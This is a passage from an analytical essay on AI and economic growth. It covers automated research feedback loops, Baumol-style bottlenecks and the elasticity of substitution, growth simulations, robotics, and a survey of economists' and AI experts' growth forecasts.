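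Research has diminishing returns, because the easier discoveries tend to come first. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the US economy, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. In their model, growth accelerates if:

response of output to machines + response of technology to research > 1

Bloom's estimate puts the second response at 0.32. While people do most of the work, doubling the number of machines raises output much less than twofold, and the first response is only about a third. The sum is about 0.65, so growth does not accelerate. If machines can do everything, the first response is about 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling both machines and research then multiplies output by 2.5, which is more than enough to double both again. Acceleration does not require perfect automation, since a first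 response of 0.7 would be enough.

When Korinek and Suh added automated research to their model, output became infinite shortly after the tenth year of their example. Wages also recovered, because better technology made both people and machines more productive. No real economy can produce infinite output, and Korinek and Suh expect limited natural resources to eventually slow both production and research. Still, the result shows that diminishing returns to research are not enough to keep growth steady once output can buy both machines and researchers.

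These calculations apply relationships from an economy run by people to one run by machines. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason not to be confident in their own odds.

### How strong the research loop is so far

AI companies may not need to automate the whole economy to speed up AI. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists asked whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

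return to research × extra research effort from a more capable model × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

If the product is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

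They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

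The comparison could easily come out differently. Some researchers estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The actual gain could also be much lower than 9%. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which implies a gain of only 2% to 4% per point. Amodei's estimate of a 15% to 20% speed-up at Anthropic also points to a low figure. In a July 2026 note (METR, 2026), two of the researchers behind the paper called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

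AI does seem to be getting more useful for research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff used chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, and then coding agents that could write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using, but the spending doesn't measure how many more discoveries they make.

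Even if the product passed 1, the acceleration might soon fade. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If half the computation in training comes from a process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and other work outside its final training runs, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for computers. Some algorithms help only with larger models, which take more chips to train. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay before a better model speeds up research. A long delay would slow the acceleration even if each round of improvement were large.

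More revenue could relieve the shortage of chips. A more capable model brings in more money, which pays for the computing and data to build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even where better algorithms alone would not, though they expect it to work more slowly. The loop depends on AI being useful to paying customers as well as to AI researchers.

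AI could become very good at research on algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, because computers can easily check new algorithms and other programs but not the results of most work. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work than across the whole economy. This could bring solutions to old problems in mathematics and new materials from computational chemistry, while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to check and GDP grew at close to its usual rate.

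## Why output may rise little when some work stays human

Even if AI could do half of all work at no cost, output might rise by only about a fifth, because people would still have to do the other half. Economists call the remaining human work a bottleneck or a weak link. A bottleneck limits how large the gain from AI can become, whereas slow adoption delays the gain. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to this argument.

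For example, if AI produced every architectural drawing and permit application instantly and for free, houses would cost a little less. But a town could still build only as many as its electricians, plumbers and roofers had time for.

### Baumol's observation

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Mozart's day, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. When productivity rises quickly in one kind of work, its products become cheap. If people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, they spend a smaller share of their income on those products, and further improvements matter less to the economy. The Stanford economist Jones (2025)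 summarises this by saying that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, noted in a review of a 2021 report on explosive growth that a single combine harvester in Illinois had brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so even a remarkable improvement in harvesting barely changes total output.

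The same thing can slow growth in a whole economy. Suppose people start by spending half their income on product A and half on product B. Each worker making A produces 20% more of it every year, while output per worker for B never changes. Overall productivity grows by about 10% a year at first. After 25 years, A is about a hundred times cheaper relative to B. If people are fairly reluctant to replace B with A, A's share of spending falls to about 9%, and overall productivity growth falls below 2%, even though A is still improving by 20% a year.

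Computers are the closest precedent for AI. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew. The figures stop before most of the data-centre boom, which may have reversed some of the fall.

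### How much a scarce input limits output

The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. When the elasticity is below 1, firms use more of the cheaper input but spend less on it in total.

Economists usually write output as a combination of the two kinds of work:

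k = (1 − e) ÷ e

output = [(1 − s) × (human work)^(−k) + s × (AI work)^(−k)]^(−1/k)

Here *e* is the elasticity, *s* is the share of costs that goes to the work AI takes over, and every quantity starts at 1. As the supply of AI work grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero. With *e* below 1, this leaves:

output = (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

Suppose AI takes over half of all work, so *s* is 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output doubles. If the elasticity is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25 and output rises by only 19%. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level for several shares and elasticities.

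| Share of work that becomes unlimited | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 | 32 |

Economists who agree on what AI can do may still disagree greatly about output, because a modest difference in the elasticity of substitution has a large effect. If AI does nine-tenths of all work, output rises by 78% at an elasticity of 0.2 and 32-fold at 0.6.

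GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it 50% of the economy's inputs, according to Charles Jones's essay "AI and Our Economic Future" in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. This is how the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, describes the figure on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026). Taylor doesn't mention an elasticity, but 0.2 reproduces the figure. The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses an elasticity of 0.3 and assumes that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP. Those values also give 19%, although the paper prints 18%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain in that paper is 50%.

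A rise of 19% over 20 years adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, which is within the range most economists forecast. An economist could therefore accept that AI will do all cognitive work, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and still expect fairly ordinary growth.

The formula understates the gain because it assumes that the people AI replaces add nothing to the remaining work, and that firms don't invest more than before. In an economy where people did all the work, those displaced from the automated half could move to the other half and double the human work done there. Output would then rise by 138% instead of 19%. The same move explains how Erdil and Besiroglu got a 100-fold increase from automating nine-tenths of tasks. The table gives a tenfold rise at their elasticity of 0.5, and moving everyone into the last tenth of tasks multiplies output by ten again.

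In practice an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, and some of the remaining inputs are land and buildings, which displaced workers can't replace. If the elasticity is 0.2, automating half of all work would probably raise output by between 19% and 138%.

The right elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 after looking at research on how easily capital replaces labour. The average in one review of that research is 0.3, and estimates in newer studies range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also include firms' ability to automate more tasks when labour becomes expensive. But all of this research is based on ordinary price changes, so it can't show what firms would do if half of their inputs became free. They might redesign their products to need less of the scarce work, for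 example by building more of each house in a factory.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and in US private business as a whole, then judge how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

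By one estimate, machines get better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people get better at theirs. But better machines helped mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines improved as quickly as they did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

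AI's effect on growth therefore depends mostly on how quickly it takes over work that machines have never done. Automating half of the tasks that people still do would take about 40 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, or about 16 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%.

Jones and Tonetti used these findings to simulate future growth. In their model, automation also speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. An earlier draft, from January 2026, put this gain at 19%, which is unrelated to the 19% from automating cognitive work.

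Their other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, well above the actual US rate of 2.6% in 2026, so the real economy has not followed it so far.

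Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model, but if machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the simulation based on historical patterns, these two futures look the same for 75 years, so several decades of growth near 2% would be little evidence about whether an explosion is possible. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

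The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements about past automation. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as those judgements imply, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the paper's "weak link". The data also end in 2023 at the latest, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI.

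*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a different model in which people also keep their last tasks for a long time. In this model, AI learns from data that firms produce as they work. Even when all tasks are eventually automated, the share done by people falls along a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. In one simple case, if the share falls from 20% to 10% between the tenth year and the twentieth, it doesn't reach 5% until the fortieth. But growth becomes explosive in the model once firms can invest in more capital, so people keeping some tasks for a long time doesn't always keep growth slow.

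### Jobs in which every step has to succeed

Individual jobs also have bottlenecks. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather, although most of the shuttle worked. The economist Michael Kremer later used the accident as a model for production in which one bad step can ruin everything else. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

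Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) applies this idea to AI. In their model, a product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose a consultant's report has five parts and she does each to 90% of the ideal standard. The whole report reaches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. If AI does four parts perfectly, the report rises to 90%, limited only by her own part. She can now spend all her time on that part, which probably improves it too. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

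In this model, workers can earn more after partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. Forecasters who simply add up the tasks that AI could do will overestimate how many workers it displaces. Automating one task also changes whether it is worth automating another, so firms may wait and then automate several together, even if AI improves smoothly. Output could therefore barely respond to better AI for years and then rise suddenly.

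Radiology shows how this can affect a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones noted in his May 2026 slides that there are now more of them and that they earn more. He explained that radiologists do much more than read scans. He expects the opposite outcome for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

AI also seems to be more useful when the steps it can do are next to one another. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that workers tend to give AI several consecutive steps, and that AI does fewer of the steps it could do when they are scattered through a job. An exposure figure that only counts suitable steps doesn't account for their order. The paper also shows that small improvements in AI can have disproportionate effects, since automating one more step may join two chains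 of AI steps.

Software is the clearest test so far, because AI has improved at programming faster than at most other work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

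A bottleneck could explain these numbers. If the elasticity between coding and the other work behind a release is 0.5, they fit a process in which coding makes up about 36% of the cost. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. This calculation is rough, since 180% is the largest increase in the study and more code isn't always more useful code. Slow adoption could also explain some of the gap, because teams may not yet have changed how they review and release software. If releases catch up with coding over the next few years, slow adoption was the better explanation. The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand for software is a separate limit.

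### Bottlenecks in research

In most optimistic models, fast growth depends on AI speeding up research. Benjamin Jones argued in a 2025 paper that bottlenecks can limit this effect too. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones looked at the share of research costs that goes to work AI can do, much as they did for the whole economy. If AI made half of a laboratory's work unlimited and the elasticity were 0.2, the formula implies that the laboratory's output would rise by 19%, or more if its staff could shift to the remaining work.

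Charles Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Amodei expects AI to make those decisions too. If he is right, the bottleneck will move from choosing hypotheses to running experiments that need time, equipment or human volunteers.

### Has Epoch refuted the argument?

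Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects are "overrated". Their GATE model produces explosive growth before full automation, and when they strengthened its bottlenecks, growth usually still accelerated sharply. They warn that a modeller who keeps adding obstacles until growth looks normal may be forcing the expected answer.

GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because its default elasticity is equivalent to about 0.6, twice the value they use. In the simple formula, unlimited AI for half of all work raises output by 183% at an elasticity of 0.6 but by 35% at 0.3. But Potlogea and Ho's tests suggest that a lower elasticity alone would not bring growth in GATE back to normal.

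In the GATE model, AI eventually automates every task, so every bottleneck is temporary and people have a strong reason to invest in removing it. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth when they assume machines can do everything, but they expect automating the last tasks to take decades. Potlogea and Ho's result is good evidence that bottlenecks needn't stop growth while AI is rapidly taking over more work, but weak evidence about whether AI will soon take over physical work, which the model does not treat separately.

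### When a bottleneck means that AGI has not arrived

Tom Cunningham objects that human bottlenecks can't exist in a world with AGI, which he defines as AI that can do every task a person can. He reads Charles Jones and Tonetti, Gans, and Benjamin Jones as predicting modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away. If they are so confident of that timeline, he would like to know why.

Most AI leaders use a less demanding definition of AGI. Amodei and Hassabis, for example, define it by its cognitive abilities, so it could exist in 2028 while people still did most nursing, plumbing and childcare. Hassabis could then be right about his date, and Jones could be right that automating all cognitive work raises output by 19%. Cunningham could also be right that a machine able to do everything would transform the economy, since the three would be using "AGI" to mean different machines.

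The difference between "most" and "every" may also explain a survey result that puzzles Cunningham. In the 2026 survey's rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Cunningham thinks this is close to his own definition, yet the experts expected annual growth through 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow progress, or about 45% more output after 25 years. With an elasticity of 0.2, the formula gives the same gain if AI does 77% of all work in unlimited amounts. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their answer is consistent with a strong bottleneck in the remaining work.

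Some human work could remain even with Cunningham's AGI, because people may want a human teacher or therapist even if they can't tell the difference in quality. Cunningham replies that this would affect workers' share of national income, but the output of everything else could still double every year. He also points out that people have been moving away from human-made goods for 200 years, from the local tailor to the catalogue and from live musicians to recordings. A preference for human service would seriously limit growth only if people insisted on it for a large part of what they buy.

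### Will robots remove the bottleneck?

We can't use definitions to work out when machines will be able to do physical work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for at least several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to different views of when general-purpose robots will arrive. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the May version of Jones's fastest simulation, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at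 least 30% by then.

Bayesian Investor argues in the post that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. The post's claim is that robot software can now learn much as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are in ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor cites recent work on robot dexterity, including a system called ALOHA Unleashed, as a sign that better software can make up for limited hardware.

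This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The post relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and assumes that the same trend applies to physical tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software work, where an AI can easily try again after a mistake, unlike a robot that drops a patient. Jones prefers a comparison with self-driving cars, which still don't drive everywhere more than 20 years after they raced across a desert in 2005. That comparison may be too pessimistic about robots with modern AI, for the reasons Patel gave Karpathy, but it concerns physical work.

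Robots' limited ability is more likely to prevent this than their cost. Workers outside cognitive occupations make up about 38% of US employment, or roughly 60 million people. At $100,000 each, the price Erdil and Besiroglu give for some industrial robots, one robot for every such worker would cost about $6 trillion. That is around a fifth of a year's US GDP, or about 2% of GDP a year if spread over ten years. The country could afford this if the robots could do the work, although building tens of millions of them would take time.

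Bayesian Investor still expects limits after 2030, mainly from energy. These could keep growth below 30% even with capable robots, but they wouldn't necessarily keep it near 2%, because the energy supply can grow much faster than the number of workers.

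## Do the two sides disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and thinks they differ because forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and thirteen co-authors surveyed economists and AI experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Karger's team thinks the main disagreement is about what capable AI would do to the economy.

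If Cunningham is right, economists should raise their growth forecasts as they watch AI improve, and the dispute will mostly end. But if Karger's team is right, an economist and the head of an AI company could see the same AI developed and still expect very different growth.

### What the published forecasts show

Karger's team quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham gives less weight to economic questions, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and how easily its services replace human ones.

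The lowest and highest growth figures in Cunningham's collection support him. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect less than 5% of work, while Korinek and Suh assumed that machines would eventually do all of it. Those assumptions differ enough to explain the gap between their growth figures without any difference in economic theory. Karger's team partly agree, noting that Acemoglu and the optimists share much of the theory but apply it to very different assumptions about AI.

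Some studies in the collection also show how much results vary when the AI is the same but the economy differs. In the IMF study's preferred scenario, AI raises productivity in Luxembourg by 2% over five years, more than four times the gain in Romania. The ECB study's estimates over ten years range from 1.5% in Ireland to 3.3% in Belgium. The BIS economists found that the same productivity gain raises output twice as much if it occurs in industries that make consumer goods rather than investment goods. These differences are twofold to fourfold, while Korinek and Suh's figure is about 250 times Acemoglu's.

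Cunningham's diagnosis fits the low forecasts less well. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, mainly because they interpret the evidence on existing AI differently from the way he does. McKinsey's 2023 forecast alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

Published forecasts also can't show what Acemoglu would predict for a machine that could do all human work, because he never made that calculation. Cunningham has to infer that people who forecast low growth would predict fast growth if they expected the same AI as Korinek. A survey can ask similar forecasters how much growth they would expect from that AI.

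### A survey with the AI held constant

Karger's team ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers.

Each person forecast US growth, then forecast it again assuming each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. They also said how likely each scenario was. The table gives examples from the scenarios, with the economists' average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

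| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | AI does half of one-day jobs | AI does almost all five-day jobs | AI surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Physical work | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots wash dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory |
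| Probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The researchers told people that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. So high costs and unreliability, which explain much of the slow adoption so far, can't explain low growth in these scenarios.

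Participants took the survey seriously, spending eight hours on it on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. But only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger's team adjusted the results for experience and region, which made little difference, but no adjustment can rule out that people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts think differently from those who declined.

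### Why economists still forecast 2.5%

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% average for 2021 to 2025. These answers look inconsistent until one weights the growth forecast for each scenario by its probability:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The overall forecast is low because economists expect little extra growth even from very capable AI. If they had all been certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast would have risen only to 3.3%.

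However, the 3.3% figure is weak evidence about how AGI would affect growth. It covers growth from 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, so the most capable systems might not exist until after the growth period ends.

The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are a better test, because firms would have had about fifteen years to adopt the technology. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year and the median superforecaster 4.0%. AI experts expected 5.3%, up from 3.7% for 2025 to 2029. All of these are far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei considers possible.

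Slow adoption doesn't seem to be the economists' main reason for forecasting such low growth so far ahead. They also forecast the share of working hours in which people would use generative AI, which was about 3% in 2024. In the rapid scenario, their median was 24% for 2030 and 62% for 2050. They therefore expected AI to assist most work by mid-century, but growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow progress. Some of that use could be light, since an hour counts as assisted even if AI does only a little of the work.

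GDP growth also understates how much the economists expected AI to raise productivity. Under rapid progress, they forecast that output per hour would grow by 4.0% a year around 2050, twice as fast as under slow progress. GDP would grow more slowly because fewer people would work. The median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 59% under slow progress. The extra two points of productivity growth are more than Goldman Sachs forecast, although Goldman did not assume AI nearly as capable.

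*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute's summary of the survey, reports different reasons from the fifth of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030. Many of them expected AI to produce breakthroughs in science and technology that would outweigh an ageing population and political instability. That expectation is partly about economics and partly about whether AI can do original science, so even a well-designed survey can't separate the two completely.

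### How the researchers divided up the disagreement

Karger's team used variance decomposition to find out which disagreement matters more. Variance measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is. The team pooled all the economists' forecasts, including the range of growth each one thought possible, and divided the total variance into four parts.

An example with two imaginary forecasters shows how the method works. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. They largely agree about what rapid progress would do but disagree about how likely it is. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%. The rest comes from each forecaster's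 own uncertainty.

The real economists gave the opposite pattern.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will come | 4.9% | 5.0% |
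| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will come | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that annual growth in 2045 to 2049 would be below 1% and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 7%. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from disagreement about how AI would affect growth.

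The economists disagreed most about the rapid scenario. The published figures imply that their central growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points in that scenario and 0.5 points in the other two combined. Economists who gave a higher probability to rapid progress also forecast slightly higher growth overall, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal with those of the other economists.

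### Does the result apply to AI company leaders?

The decomposition measures disagreement within a group, and the headline result covers only economists, so it doesn't directly explain why economists disagree with Amodei or Hassabis. When Karger's team pooled the economists with the AI experts, disagreement about growth within a scenario still made up 15.5% of the variance for 2025 to 2029, compared with 0.4% for disagreement about which scenario will occur. But the pool included only 27 company employees, whom the researchers chose at random from research and engineering staff, so it provides little evidence about the views of the people who run the companies.

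There is a deeper problem in the way the method measures disagreement about AI. The 0.3% comes from a product:

disagreement about which scenario will come = (spread in the probabilities of rapid progress)² × (extra growth from rapid progress)²

The published figures imply that the economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and that the economists expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is therefore typically makes their growth forecasts differ by less than 0.1 points (0.08 times one point). Disagreement about growth within a scenario typically makes them differ by about 0.6 points.

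Suppose the economists had expected rapid progress to add seven points to growth. The same spread in probabilities would then make their growth forecasts differ by about 0.6 points, as much as their disagreement about AI's effects does. If they had expected still more growth, as Amodei does, disagreement about AI progress would matter more than disagreement about its effects, unless they also disagreed more about the effects. So the 0.3% is small partly because the economists share the belief that AI won't change growth much. They still disagree about how fast AI will progress, since a quarter of them gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less and another quarter gave it at least 60%.

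Two technical choices reduce the influence of extreme views. The researchers treated growth forecasts above 10% as 10% to stop outliers from dominating the variance, although some AI experts had forecast much more. They also dropped people who gave inconsistent answers, which excluded 22% of the AI experts from the analysis of growth up to 2030. Someone could fail this check by giving rapid AI progress a high probability but overall growth a narrow range, so the check may have removed some of the strongest believers in rapid progress.

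The method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because the researchers asked for a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. It therefore counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects, even though that disagreement is about AI. The economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so a rough calculation suggests that this miscounting accounts for one or two of the 16 percentage points.

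### What people may have imagined

Two economists who both assume rapid progress may picture different machines. The rapid scenario includes both AI that only just meets its description and Amodei's country of geniuses. If each economist imagines a different one of these, their growth forecasts will differ because of their views about AI, but the decomposition will count the difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers also describe the rapid scenario as AI that surpasses people at "most" cognitive and physical tasks in one place and at "many" in another.

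Karger's team don't think this affected the results much. In their written explanations, people who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. A mistake that everyone makes doesn't create disagreement, so this is somewhat reassuring about the decomposition. It is less so about the 3.5% forecast, because people who assumed slower progress in robotics were forecasting growth in a world where physical work is still a bottleneck.

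The researchers also acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question. The answers give some reason to suspect this. Members of the public forecast growth of 2.4% for 2025 to 2029, almost the same as the economists, though few of them can have had an economic model in mind. Even in the slow scenario, the economists expected growth of 2.0% for 2045 to 2049, while the two official long-run forecasts in the paper are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists may have started from the recent rate of 2.4% and adjusted it a little.

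If so, the economists' forecast for slow progress is too high, their forecast for rapid progress is too low, or both. In each case, the survey would understate how much economists think AI matters. It is hard to say by how much, because past growth is also a sensible starting point for a forecast. Several economists in the survey pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

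A later survey provides a partial check on the main finding. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers that it surveys every month. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the original sample, but the median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was again 2.5%.

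For 2045 to 2049, the panel's economists forecast 3.0% growth, half a percentage point more than the original sample. Their forecasts were about half a point higher in every scenario, including the slow one, so their greater confidence in AI probably explains little of the increase. The two groups were different people, so the comparison doesn't show how economists' forecasts change when they change their minds about AI, but it supports Karger's team. Among economists, stronger belief in rapid AI progress does not seem to lead to much higher growth forecasts.

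The panel also includes more people from the industry. When it began in 2025, 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In February the median AI expert on the panel expected growth of 6.0% a year for 2045 to 2049 if AI progressed rapidly, and at least a quarter of the AI experts expected 11% or more. The median economist expected 4.0%. So some AI experts share Amodei's view of AI's effect on growth, but few economists do.

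### When the panel expects AGI

The panel's forecasts also show that the leaders of AI companies and most other experts disagree widely about AI itself. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and it published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

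The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Hassabis expects AGI about twenty years earlier, in 2028 or 2029. His definition differs but is not obviously easier to meet. Karger's team cite a survey by Grace and colleagues in which 2,778 AI researchers outside the panel gave a similar median date, 2047, for AI that outperforms people at every task.

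These dates are hard to reconcile with the panel's view of the rapid scenario. In February the median expert gave a 20% chance that rapid progress would best describe AI in 2030. The later answers imply about the same chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), even though the AGI definition leaves out robots. The most likely explanation is that the two questions set different standards. The rapid scenario only has to describe AI better than the moderate one does, while AGI has to meet its standard in every occupation. If so, many panellists do not equate the rapid scenario with full AGI, and their growth forecasts for it do not apply to the kind of AI Cunningham has in mind.

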